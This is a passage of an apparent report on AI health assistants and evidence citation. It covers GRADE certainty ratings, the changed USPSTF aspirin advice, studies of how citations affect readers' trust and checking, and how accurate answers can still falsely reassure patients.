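To judge risk of bias, Core GRADE users look at how much the flawed studies contribute to the pooled result. If those studies carry more than about 55% to 65% of the statistical weight, users normally rate the evidence down. If sound studies contribute enough, users compare the two groups and, where the results clearly differ, rely only on the sound studies. For example, in a review of whether corticosteroids shorten hospital stays for pneumonia, six flawed trials with 359 patients suggested a reduction of 4.4 days, while three sound trials with 1,288 patients suggested 1.0 day. The reviewers used the 1.0-day figure. A chatbot that cited the flawed trials could tell a patient to expect more than four times that benefit, and its sources would still be real and support the statement.

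Publication bias is harder to detect from citations. Guyatt and colleagues describe an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 remained unpublished and 11 were published as positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials (48 of 51) looked positive, while the FDA considered 51% of all the trials (38 of 74) positive. An assistant could cite every published trial accurately and still make these drugs look far better than they are.

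A panel can also rate observational evidence up. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists three reasons:

- The effect is large. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 can justify one level, and a relative risk above 5 or below 0.2 can justify two.
- The effect grows with the dose.
- Any remaining differences between the groups would have made the effect look smaller. For example, the treated patients may have been sicker at the start and still done better.

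Core GRADE keeps only two reasons for raising the certainty of evidence, a large effect and a dose-response pattern. Babies who slept on their fronts had 4.46 times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who slept on their backs, which is a large enough effect to raise the certainty by one level. A dose-response pattern needs more care because a different factor can produce it. Studies once found that the more coffee people drank, the more often they developed pancreatic cancer, but the real cause was smoking, and heavy smokers drank more coffee.

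The final GRADE rating of certainty in the evidence is high, moderate, low or very low. *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*, a review that uses GRADE, gives typical definitions. Moderate certainty means the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. Very low certainty means the true effect is probably substantially different from the estimate.

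### From certainty to advice

According to *Core GRADE 7* (2025), a panel makes a strong recommendation when the good consequences clearly outweigh the bad, and a conditional or weak one when the balance is less clear. In the same article, Guyatt advises that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when the certainty of the evidence is high or moderate. *Nature of the evidence base and approaches to guide nutrition interventions* explains that most patients should follow a strong recommendation, but people with different values may reasonably make different choices when a recommendation is weak.

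High-certainty evidence doesn't guarantee a strong recommendation in favour of a treatment. Trials can establish that a drug prevents a few heart attacks, and a panel can still advise against it because it also causes bleeding.

Many health pages use other systems. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine ranks evidence mainly by type of study. US family medicine journals use SORT (Strength of Recommendation Taxonomy), which favours evidence on outcomes that patients notice, such as heart attacks, over laboratory measurements. The Task Force's letter grades combine the size of the net benefit with the panel's certainty about it.

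| | Oxford levels (2011, for treatments) | SORT | USPSTF grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1: systematic review of randomised trials | A: consistent, good-quality evidence on outcomes patients notice | A: high certainty of a substantial net benefit |
| Middle | 2: a randomised trial, or an observational study with a dramatic effect; 3: a non-randomised comparison | B: inconsistent or limited-quality evidence on such outcomes | B: at least moderate certainty of a worthwhile net benefit; C: a small net benefit |
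| Bottom | 4: case series and similar studies; 5: reasoning from biology | C: expert opinion, usual practice or laboratory outcomes | D: no net benefit, or net harm; I: insufficient evidence |
| Aspirin | 1, for preventing non-fatal heart attacks | Probably A, for the same effect | D, for starting at 67 |

The Oxford and SORT labels in the last row come from applying each system's rules to the trials that the Task Force pooled. The D is the Task Force's own grade. The Task Force uses a D to advise against something, sometimes on the basis of very good trials, but to a lay reader it looks like a poor mark for the evidence. A C is just as confusing, because in SORT it can mean that a recommendation rests only on opinion, while the Task Force gives a C when it is at least moderately certain that the net benefit is small.

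The American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association (AHA) use another pair of labels. PcMED Project's *ACC / AHA Guideline Recommendations* reports that in 2019 the two groups rated the evidence on aspirin for people aged 40 to 70 as level A (high quality) but the recommendation as class IIb (weak). A chatbot that passed on only the "A" would make a weak recommendation look like firm advice.

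### The aspirin advice of 2016 and 2022

In 2022, the Task Force changed its advice for every age group it covered, including that of the 67-year-old woman. In this table, "raised risk" means a chance of at least 10% of a heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years. The grades don't apply to people with an increased risk of bleeding.

| Age | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | I: insufficient evidence | C: individual decision at raised risk |
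| 50–59 | B: start at raised risk | C: individual decision at raised risk |
| 60–69 | C: individual decision at raised risk | D: do not start |
| 70 and over | I: insufficient evidence | D: do not start |

Between the two statements, researchers completed three large trials, ARRIVE, ASCEND and ASPREE. These suggested that the benefits of aspirin might not outweigh the risks for people without heart disease, according to Healio's *USPSTF advises against aspirin for primary CVD prevention* (2021). The 2022 review also had much more data on older people, with more than 37,000 trial participants aged 70 or over. This helped the Task Force replace "insufficient evidence" with a clear answer for that group.

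The other change concerned bowel cancer. In 2016, the USPSTF counted a lower risk of bowel cancer among the benefits of aspirin. The Women's Health Study, a large trial, had found 18% lower odds of bowel cancer after 17.5 years, but newer data showed the effect did not persist between 17.5 and 26 years. In ASPREE, the odds of dying from bowel cancer were higher with aspirin (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.95). The USPSTF stopped counting cancer prevention as a benefit, though it did not treat the ASPREE result as firm evidence of harm.

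Without that benefit, the risk of bleeding mattered more. Low-dose aspirin raised the odds of major gastrointestinal bleeding by 58% and of bleeding inside the skull by 31%. The Task Force also used a computer model to estimate aspirin's lifetime effect. For people who start taking it in their sixties, the model generally predicted a loss of life-years. After adjusting for quality of life, the result ranged from slightly negative to slightly positive.

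The statement to the woman that aspirin was an individual decision therefore matches the 2016 advice for her age group, but not the current advice. Showing a certainty label beside the link wouldn't have helped her, because the label was "moderate certainty" in both years. The Task Force applied it to a small net benefit for her age group in 2016 and to no net benefit in 2022.

### What makes a source current

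A source is current if its publisher has not replaced or withdrawn it and later evidence has not superseded it. Software can often check for a replacement. The Task Force's 2016 page, for example, has a notice at the top linking to the 2022 statement. But many retrieval systems split pages into short passages, so a passage about people in their sixties from much further down the 2016 page could reach the model without the notice. A developer should therefore store the notice with every passage from the page, or delete the page from the collection.

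Rejecting every old page would also exclude pages that are still mostly sound. Of 19 recommendations that the US Preventive Services Task Force revisited in 2022, only the one on aspirin needed a major revision, according to MDedge's *These USPSTF recommendations should be on your radar*. A rule based on age alone would have discarded the other 18 pages to catch that one.

Readers also can't easily tell whether later evidence has overtaken a page, because the publisher may not have checked. AcademyHealth (2026) reports in *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* that the Task Force met on 19 and 20 November 2026, its first meeting to take up recommendations since March 2025. Members discussed draft recommendations on cervical cancer screening, alcohol and depression around childbirth, but aspirin was not among the topics reported. The 2022 statement is still the Task Force's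 latest on aspirin, but the lack of a replacement doesn't mean the Task Force has reaffirmed it.

Part of the 2022 statement is already becoming outdated, because it suggests estimating a person's risk with a calculator that often overestimates it. Patient Care Online (2025) reported that with the newer PREVENT calculator, about 4.2 million US adults aged 40 to 59 would no longer reach the 10% threshold. An assistant could therefore quote the threshold correctly but refer a 55-year-old to a calculator whose estimates are often too high.

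In June 2026, the ACC (2026) issued a newer statement on aspirin and similar drugs that complicates the woman's case further. Under its recommendations, which Guideline Central (2026) reproduces, low-dose aspirin "might be considered" for people aged 40 to 70 who have a higher cardiovascular risk and no raised risk of bleeding. The Task Force advises against that option at 67. The ACC also warns of major bleeding, and suggests that aspirin may now add little because statins and other measures already prevent many heart attacks.

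So "an individual decision" is a defensible summary of the ACC's position for some people her age, but not of the Task Force's position. A good answer would tell her that the Task Force advises against starting, that the ACC would consider it for selected people at higher risk, and when each body published its advice. If the chatbot cites only the 2016 page, she won't learn either body's current position.

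Even recent secondhand summaries can change the strength of advice. NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises research for doctors, wrote that under the ACC statement low-dose aspirin "is recommended" for people aged 40 to 70. The ACC's own phrase was "might be considered". An assistant that relied on the summary could pass on much firmer advice than the ACC gave, and checking the answer against the summary would not reveal the error. Assistants should therefore cite the body that made a recommendation whenever they can.

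### Whether the evidence applies

Evidence is applicable if the findings from the people studied also hold for the person asking. In GRADE, a poor match between that person and the people studied counts as indirectness and can lower the certainty of the evidence. The same trials can therefore give strong evidence for one patient and weaker evidence for another.

The relative effect of a treatment often carries over from one group to another better than the absolute effect. The Task Force found no sign that aspirin's relative effect on bleeding changes with age, but older people bleed more often to begin with. As an invented example, if 1,000 younger people went ten years without aspirin, 50 would have a non-fatal heart attack and 5 would have a major gastrointestinal bleed. With the Task Force's odds ratios of 0.88 and 1.58, aspirin would prevent about 6 heart attacks and cause about 3 bleeds.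 In an older group with 70 heart attacks and 20 bleeds per 1,000 without aspirin, it would prevent about 8 heart attacks and cause about 11 bleeds. The evidence would support "Aspirin lowers the odds of a heart attack by 12%" equally well for both groups, but the balance of benefit and harm would be very different.

The treatment in the source also has to match the one in the question. The Task Force advises against starting aspirin in one's sixties but explains why continuing it can be different. Someone who already had a 10% risk in their forties or fifties will usually have a higher risk by their sixties than someone who has just reached 10%, so they may gain more by continuing.

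### How well AI systems judge evidence

Several teams have tested whether language models can judge risk of bias in trials. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* compared models' judgements with those of Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews. The models matched Cochrane's overall judgement 57.5% of the time when assessing the effect of being assigned to a treatment, and 70% of the time when assessing the effect of following it. On six narrower judgements, they matched Cochrane 65.2% of the time and the study's own reviewers 74.2% of the time, so their measured accuracy depended on which experts they were compared with.

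*Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found that ChatGPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on risk of bias more often than some pairs of humans agree with each other, but less often than the best pairs, who agree about 80% of the time. Models do best when the criteria are explicit. In *Can AI assess literature like experts?*, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 came closest to human ratings on checklists with well-defined answers.

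*Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* found a similar pattern in GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models agreed best with people on a study's design and type of data, and were less accurate on sampling, validity and data analysis. Gemini also rated weak studies more favourably than people did, which is more dangerous for patients than rating them too harshly. These models are at least a generation old, and newer ones will probably do better.

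A model that scored perfectly on risk of bias would still be untested on most of GRADE. A model can assess risk of bias by reading one trial, but it has to compare all the trials to assess inconsistency and consider unpublished trials to assess publication bias.

For common questions, a guideline panel has already graded the evidence, so a health assistant only has to find the panel's rating and report it accurately. This is easier than grading, but assistants still make mistakes. In the test of exact quotations by Zhang and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 5 sometimes stated the guidelines' advice more firmly than the guidelines did. Developers could have software compare the verb in each answer with the panel's label and flag verbs that are too strong.

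### Retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper when it can no longer vouch for the findings, for example because of fraud or a serious error. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without internet access. Given the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers, the models wrongly described most as not retracted (82% for GPT OSS 120B, 84% for Gemma 3 27B and 88% for DeepSeek R1 72B). When a model did identify a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason. There were only 28 false alarms among 34,070 papers that had not been retracted.

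The result is unsurprising, since a retracted paper usually reads like any other and may have been retracted after the model was trained. It is also weak evidence about assistants that can search. Software can catch retracted papers with the same kind of check that catches invented references, by looking up each cited paper in PubMed or Crossref before the patient sees the answer. PubMed marks retracted papers, and Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly papers, offers a free list of retractions.

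This check misses papers that relied on the retracted one. If a systematic review pooled ten trials and a journal later retracts the largest, the review may stay online without any warning. An assistant that cites the review would also need to check its trials, which is feasible when the review lists them with identifiers.

### Putting certainty into plain words

GRADE already has a convention for expressing certainty in ordinary sentences, which suits lay answers well:

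| Certainty | Standard wording |
|---|---|
| High | The treatment reduces the risk |
| Moderate | The treatment probably reduces the risk |
| Low | The treatment may reduce the risk |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect on the risk |

Writers can also give the size of the effect, with phrases such as "reduces slightly" or "makes little or no difference". The 67-year-old woman could then read: "Low-dose aspirin slightly lowers the chance of a non-fatal heart attack, but it raises the chance of serious bleeding. For people who start at 60 or older, it probably has no overall benefit." This gives her far more information than a link would. "Probably" reflects the Task Force's moderate certainty, though the match is approximate because the Task Force rates its certainty about the net benefit, while GRADE rates certainty for each outcome.

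Words like "may" and "probably" are useful only if they come from a real rating of the evidence. Language models often write them because they are common in medical text. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* sets conditions for claiming to use the method, including explicit consideration of every reason for rating the evidence up or down. A model doesn't meet these conditions if it adds "probably" because the word sounds right.

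One fair objection is that the ratings themselves depend on judgement. Guyatt and colleagues compare three reviews that required one, two and three serious flaws, respectively, before rating a study at high risk of bias. They consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and a higher one questionable, and they admit that nobody knows how often a risk of bias produces actual bias. According to a letter responding to *Why Core GRADE is needed*, people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies. That can happen, but a bare link to a flawed study also lends it credibility, without giving reasons that a reader could dispute.

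Panels can agree on a treatment's effects and still give different advice. The Task Force and the ACC both accept that aspirin can prevent some cardiovascular events and that it causes major bleeding. They differ on whether anyone in their sixties should start taking it, which depends partly on how much people value avoiding a heart attack compared with avoiding a bleed. An assistant can report the effects plainly and then explain where the advice differs.

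A more serious risk is that lay readers will misunderstand the labels. They could easily take "low certainty" to mean "this doesn't work", when it means that nobody knows how well it works. They could also read "You may take aspirin" as either a statement about evidence or permission. Assistants should therefore leave out the letters and levels, use "may" only to describe a treatment's effect, and briefly give the reason for the uncertainty, such as "only small studies have tested this". If no panel has rated the evidence, the assistant should say so and describe the kind of study it found.

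## What citations do to readers' trust and checking

A link protects a patient only if she opens it or someone has already checked it for her. Most attribution rules are based on the assumption that readers will use the sources they are given. Researchers have tested this assumption by asking people how much they trust answers with and without citations, and by recording what they click.

### Whether citations raise trust

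*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people typed ten questions of their own into a website. The website returned ChatGPT's answer to each question, cut to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links that a Google search had found for that answer, while others got links picked at random from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

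The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the increase came from the first citation. The gain was modest relative to the spread of ratings, which had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their figures support this only weakly. After adjustment for age, education and similar factors, having a citation raised trust by 0.39 points and the citation being random lowered it by 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13. They don't report whether this gain differs reliably from zero. They also treated about 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Random citations may have raised trust slightly or not at all.

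A random link is also easier to spot than the bad links in health answers, which usually lead to a page on the right subject. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) came closer to that situation in an experiment with 4,927 US adults, who read Google's AI summaries for nine set searches. Of these participants, 785 saw the summaries with links and 814 saw the same text without them. The links had tiny effects, raising trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.12.

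For seven of the searches, Li and Aral sometimes replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. This made no significant difference to trust. People spent about six seconds longer on pages with links. They looked hardest at their first page, but even those who got a bad link there showed no sign of noticing. The test doesn't show how people would react if every source were false, because Li and Aral changed only one link in an answer.

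The result may not apply to health questions either. Two of the nine searches were about health, one on universal healthcare and one on how often adults need vaccines, and links had no significant effect on trust in those two answers. The vaccine answer wrongly limited a ten-yearly tetanus booster to people aged 19 to 26. The linked article gave a much wider age range, so a 50-year-old who opened it could have found the mistake.

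These averages may also hide larger effects in some groups. Links raised trust more among people without a college degree, who may find a medical source harder to judge.

### How often people open the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* provides the best record of ordinary behaviour, using the browsing data of 900 US adults from March 2025. They clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of their visits to search pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

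The true share of clicks on summary links is probably a little above 1%, because Pew recorded at most three links from each summary and collected them by rerunning the searches in April, when some summaries had changed. The searches also covered every subject, and people may take more care over their health. The summaries don't explain the whole gap between 8% and 15%, because Google shows them more often for long searches and questions. Even allowing for all this, the share of clicks on summary links would be far too low to suggest that readers habitually check sources.

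People check more in experiments, where they know that someone is studying them. In the test by Ding and colleagues, participants hovered over a citation, which displayed its web address, for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Hovering is a very weak form of checking, since an address seldom shows what a page says.

Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) watched 21 people, most of them researchers or doctoral students, use both Google and one of three AI search engines. The participants clicked about four sources per question with Google and about one with the AI engines. They had to click a Google result to get an answer, so some of the extra clicks were for reading rather than checking. But one participant said of citations, "I'll just see that there is a source."

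The same people opened an average of 0.48 sources when they asked a question that leaned towards their own opinion, and 1.72 when it leaned the other way. The questions were about public debates, such as whether zoos should exist. If patients behave similarly, the 67-year-old woman will check least when the chatbot tells her what she hoped to hear about aspirin.

There is little evidence specific to health. Of the 63 chatbot users in the survey by Yun and Bickmore, 12 had cross-checked the information and 30 had followed the advice, so at least 18 seem to have followed it without cross-checking. Because the sample is so small, the true rate among similar users could plausibly be between 11% and 30% for cross-checking and between 36% and 60% for following advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites, which suggests that some people neither checked the chatbot's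 information nor acted on it. Cross-checking also doesn't always mean opening a link, since the most common choice among respondents who wanted to verify something they had read online was to ask a health professional.

### Whether people can spot a false answer unaided

Low rates of checking would matter less if people could recognise false medical claims by reading them. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people in Poland four short health texts, two true and two false. One false text claimed that 80% of patients with high blood pressure need no medication. Each participant saw all four texts as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post, and rated their credibility from 1 to 5.

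| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

People could tell true texts from false ones in every format, but the difference in how much they believed them was about half as large in the ChatGPT conversation as in the article. The format hardly affected belief in the true texts, but people believed the false ones more readily in the conversation. Frequent chatbot use did not protect people against this.

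AI alone isn't to blame, since the forum did worse. The forum posts carried a username that hinted at medical expertise, while the article had a photograph and sharing buttons, and any of these details could have influenced the ratings. The experiment also used only four texts, and one of the "true" ones, about soaking the feet in warm water to bring down a fever, rests on limited evidence. The participants were mostly women, many of them students, with an average age of 29. The experiment didn't test citations, so it can't show whether a link would have widened the gap or narrowed it further.

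### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on the suggestion of an automated system. The FDA has used the concept in deciding which clinical software to regulate. It leads to two kinds of error:

- An error of commission is following bad advice. The woman starts taking aspirin because the chatbot called it an individual decision, although a leaflet in her kitchen warns people her age against it.
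- An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. She notices signs of bleeding after a month on aspirin but doesn't call a doctor, because the chatbot never mentioned bleeding as something to watch for.

Citations are much better at helping readers catch false statements than omissions, because a link can expose an error in the sentence it supports, but a warning the answer leaves out has no link. A reader who opens a source for another reason may still come across the warning. For example, the aspirin answer's link on heart attacks would take the woman to the Task Force's advice against starting aspirin. If the answer quoted only the sentence about heart attacks, she wouldn't need to open the source and so wouldn't see that advice.

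Checking answers takes time, and most answers about common problems are right, so someone who checks ten and finds nothing wrong will reasonably check fewer of the next ten. As assistants improve, people therefore become less likely to catch a rare, serious error.

### What sources do for people who do check

The strongest evidence in favour of links comes from Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They measured whether people accepted an answer, which is more useful than a trust rating. 308 US adults answered hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw a fictional AI system's reply, which was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to real, relevant pages.

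| What the reply contained | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues found that links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, while explanations made them more likely to accept both. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the study used questions that most people get wrong unaided, so automation bias accounted for only some of it.

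The main result is the fall from 78% to 68%, but the conditions in the last two rows are closer to those of a health assistant, which nearly always explains its answers. In those rows, the share of participants who accepted the wrong answer fell by about six percentage points, from 82.8% to 76.9%. People opened at least one link in 22% of those cases. If links helped only the people who opened them, roughly a quarter of those people changed their answer as a result. That is a worthwhile benefit for a few seconds of reading, although more than three-quarters of participants still accepted the wrong answer.

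These results also show why trust ratings can mislead. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, adding links raised people's rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, but fewer people accepted the answer. The links evidently impressed some people, while others read them. A small rise in average trust, like the one Li and Aral found, therefore doesn't prove that links make people's decisions worse.

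However, this benefit depends on the accuracy of the linked pages. Those used by Kim and colleagues were generally accurate, so a reader who opened one could find that Theta was wrong. Checking an outdated page, such as the reprint of the 2016 aspirin advice, would leave the reader worse off.

Ding and colleagues found that people who checked a citation trusted the answer less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts. When people looked at a random citation, their average trust in the answer was 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citation. Their trust in the answers to their next questions did not fall, so catching one bad source apparently didn't make them suspicious of the system.

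Links can also protect people who never open them, because professionals can check the sources. Jeremy Snyder's team could count how often chatbots sent people to stem cell businesses only because the chatbots displayed links. A journalist or auditor can use the same evidence to press a company to change its search. This is a good reason to require links even if only 1% of readers click them. But pressing a company this way works more slowly than correcting a web page, because a chatbot writes a new answer for each person, and fixing one answer may leave the same error in thousands of others.

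Doctors using a tool such as OpenEvidence are better placed than patients to judge a study, and they can stop a bad answer before it reaches a patient. But they may not open the study, since, as Zhang and colleagues note, they may not have time. A hospital shouldn't rely on its doctors to catch bad answers until it has checked how often they open the sources.

### Designs that might change behaviour

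Of the designs tested, warnings on weakly supported text had the largest test. Li and Aral gave another 817 people summaries with coloured highlighting. Green meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or none. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, including on the healthcare and vaccine questions. Trust was 0.34 points lower when people saw only orange than when they saw both colours.

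People respond more strongly to warnings than to links. The experiment does not show whether they responded sensibly, because it measured trust in the whole answer and not whether people rejected the orange sentences while keeping the green ones. A patient who dismisses a whole answer over one doubtful sentence could lose good advice. People also spent about five seconds less on each highlighted page. These summaries had no links to open, and a warning placed beside a link might work better.

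Showing more links had mixed results. In the test by Ding and colleagues, 58% of the people who saw five citations per answer checked at least one during the session, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Some of that difference may be accidental, because people are more likely to move the mouse over a citation unintentionally when there are five.

Several participants in the study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues liked that Bing Copilot showed a source when they moved the mouse over a sentence. Some doubted that people outside universities would know what a bracketed number meant. Yet Copilot's users looked at no more sources than Perplexity's did, and they opened fewer. Each group had only seven people, and a good preview may make a click unnecessary, so this is weak evidence against the feature.

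Visible quotations seem more promising because they need no click, but Zhang and colleagues did not test what readers do with them. Kim and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found that people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted it. In one example, Theta's answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Readers can evidently notice a conflict when they see both conflicting statements, and a mismatch between a guideline's wording and a chatbot's should be at least as easy to notice as the one in Theta's answer.

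Designs that demand more effort from the reader have a poorer record. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero describe early trials of chatbots that hold back the answer and ask users to reason about a claim themselves. Users often pressed for the answer instead. Prompts meant to help people search better when they verify news have also had limited effects. A health assistant would be safer if software checked the sources before the answer appeared, and if the decisive passage and any warning were next to the claim, where patients will see them without choosing to check.

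## When a cited answer wrongly reassures

A system can put a warning next to a claim only if its search finds the warning and the model keeps it in the answer. An answer without the warning may cause false reassurance, leading someone to believe they don't need to act when they do.

An answer can falsely reassure someone even when every sentence in it is true and supported by a source. Suppose a man who has drunk heavily for twenty years types his liver blood results into a chatbot. It replies that they are within the normal range and links to a hospital's table of ranges, which confirms this. He decides that his liver is fine, although the answer never said so and he may well need a scan to look for scarring.

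### How true statements mislead

Answers with good citations can wrongly reassure people in at least five ways:

- Omission: the answer gives the normal range for a liver test but leaves out that people with serious liver disease can have normal results.
- Wrong population: the answer gives the age at which women at average risk should start breast screening, but the woman asking carries a gene mutation that calls for much earlier screening.
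- Outdated threshold: an old page treats a blood pressure of 135/85 as below the line for high blood pressure. US heart associations lowered that line from 140/90 to 130/80 in 2017.
- A general range applied to one person: a patient's creatinine, which rises as the kidneys fail, is within the normal range but has doubled since the last test.
- Absence of evidence read as safety: "No studies have found that this herb harms unborn babies" may be true only because nobody has studied it.

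For *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025), Wong, Ali and colleagues searched Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity for 13 diagnoses that most of the medical literature treats as controversial. When they typed only the name of the condition, both systems always mentioned the controversy. When they asked for its symptoms, Google mentioned the controversy in 56% of answers and Perplexity in 69%, although the original sources discussed it.

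In another search, about whether to have a double mastectomy for cancer, the summary stated, with a citation, that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to keep the cancer from returning. But according to the same source, the operation prevents no more cancer than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with certain mutations. A woman who read only the summary could believe that the larger operation would protect her.

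The wording of a question also changed which pages the systems cited. Wong and colleagues asked why each of 28 procedures was safe and then why it was dangerous. Of the pages cited in either answer, an average of 16% appeared in both for Google and 31% for Perplexity. Hu and colleagues found that wording did not sway Google's answers on pregnancy and baby care. The two findings are compatible because different pages can support the same answer, and "why is this safe?" is a more leading question than most.

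Omissions also made up more than 80% of the severe errors in a study of AI advice to doctors. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 AI systems on 100 real cases in which doctors had asked specialists for advice, using expert ratings of 4,249 possible actions. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The four medical tools with retrieval had the lowest error rates, so fetching documents probably helps, though these tools may differ from general chatbots in other ways.

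*IatroBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six models. GPT-5.2, for example, had an average harm score of 1.13 for what it left out and 0.09 for what it wrongly included. Claude Opus did the scoring and was also one of the models tested, so the ranking of models is less reliable than the general pattern.

### Google's summaries of liver tests

In January 2026, The Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews gave misleading answers about liver blood tests. The summaries listed normal ranges without accounting for nationality, sex, ethnicity or age, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026). Readers who compared their results with these ranges could wrongly conclude that they were healthy.

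Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, objected that the summaries put the numbers in bold, which made it easy to miss that the ranges might not apply to the reader. eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash* also reports that, more seriously, the summaries did not warn that someone can have normal results and still need urgent treatment for serious liver disease.

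Google removed the summaries for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. Two days after The Guardian's report, Gizmodo (2026) confirmed that neither search produced a summary. Google told The Guardian that it does not comment on individual removals, and that it takes action when summaries lack context. IBTimes UK reported in *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* that slightly reworded searches could still produce a summary. Blocking exact phrases is a weak remedy, because people can word the same question in many ways.

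The charity, now called Liver UK, has since joined other health charities in asking the UK government for safety standards for AI health information. Liver UK (2026) wants this information to come from trusted UK sources. That would help with ranges that differ between countries, but it wouldn't supply the missing warning, because a British hospital's table of ranges may not include one either.

Laboratories usually set a normal range by testing healthy people and taking the middle 95% of their results. The range doesn't show how many ill people also fall inside it, which is what a worried patient needs to know. For example, several common liver tests measure enzymes that leak from damaged cells, and a badly scarred liver may be leaking very little on the day of the test. A table of ranges can therefore support "your result is normal" but not "you don't have liver disease", which requires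 a study of how often the test misses the disease.

### The arithmetic of ruling out a disease

Even that study isn't enough, because the meaning of a normal result also depends on how likely the person was to have the disease before the check. Suppose a check catches 90% of people who have a disease and correctly clears 80% of people who don't. The table covers 1,000 people from the general public, 2% of whom are ill, and 1,000 from a group at raised risk, 20% of whom are ill.

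| | General public | Raised risk |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 20 | 200 |
| Ill people wrongly cleared | 2 | 20 |
| Healthy people cleared | 784 | 640 |
| Everyone cleared | 786 | 660 |
| Chance that a cleared person is ill | 1 in 393 | 1 in 33 |

In general, if *p* is the share of people who are ill,

chance of illness after being cleared = 0.10*p* ÷ (0.10*p* + 0.80(1 − *p*))

The check is equally accurate in both groups, and being cleared cuts the odds of illness to an eighth of their starting value (0.10 ÷ 0.80). But people at raised risk start with much higher odds, so after being cleared they still have about a 3% chance of being ill, higher than the 2% chance for a member of the public who has had no check.

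A health page written for the public could be right that a normal result makes the disease very unlikely, but still mislead a reader at higher risk. The assistant can't tell whether a reader is at higher risk unless it asks about things like drinking, family history and past illness.

### Tests of urgency advice

False reassurance is most dangerous when someone is deciding whether to seek emergency care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, barriers to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms,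 which gave 960 responses. Three doctors had decided in advance how urgently each patient needed care, on a four-level scale from staying at home to going to an emergency department.

Of ChatGPT Health's 64 responses to clear emergencies, 33 (51.6%) advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. These emergencies involved just two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses.

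Normal findings sometimes seemed to make the advice less urgent. All five errors on ketoacidosis came from the versions with laboratory results, and one answer called the patient's potassium and creatinine levels "reassuring". Even if those levels were normal, they did not rule out ketoacidosis. In one scenario about suicidal thoughts, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses without laboratory results but in none of the 16 with normal ones, although normal blood tests are no evidence that a suicidal person is safe.

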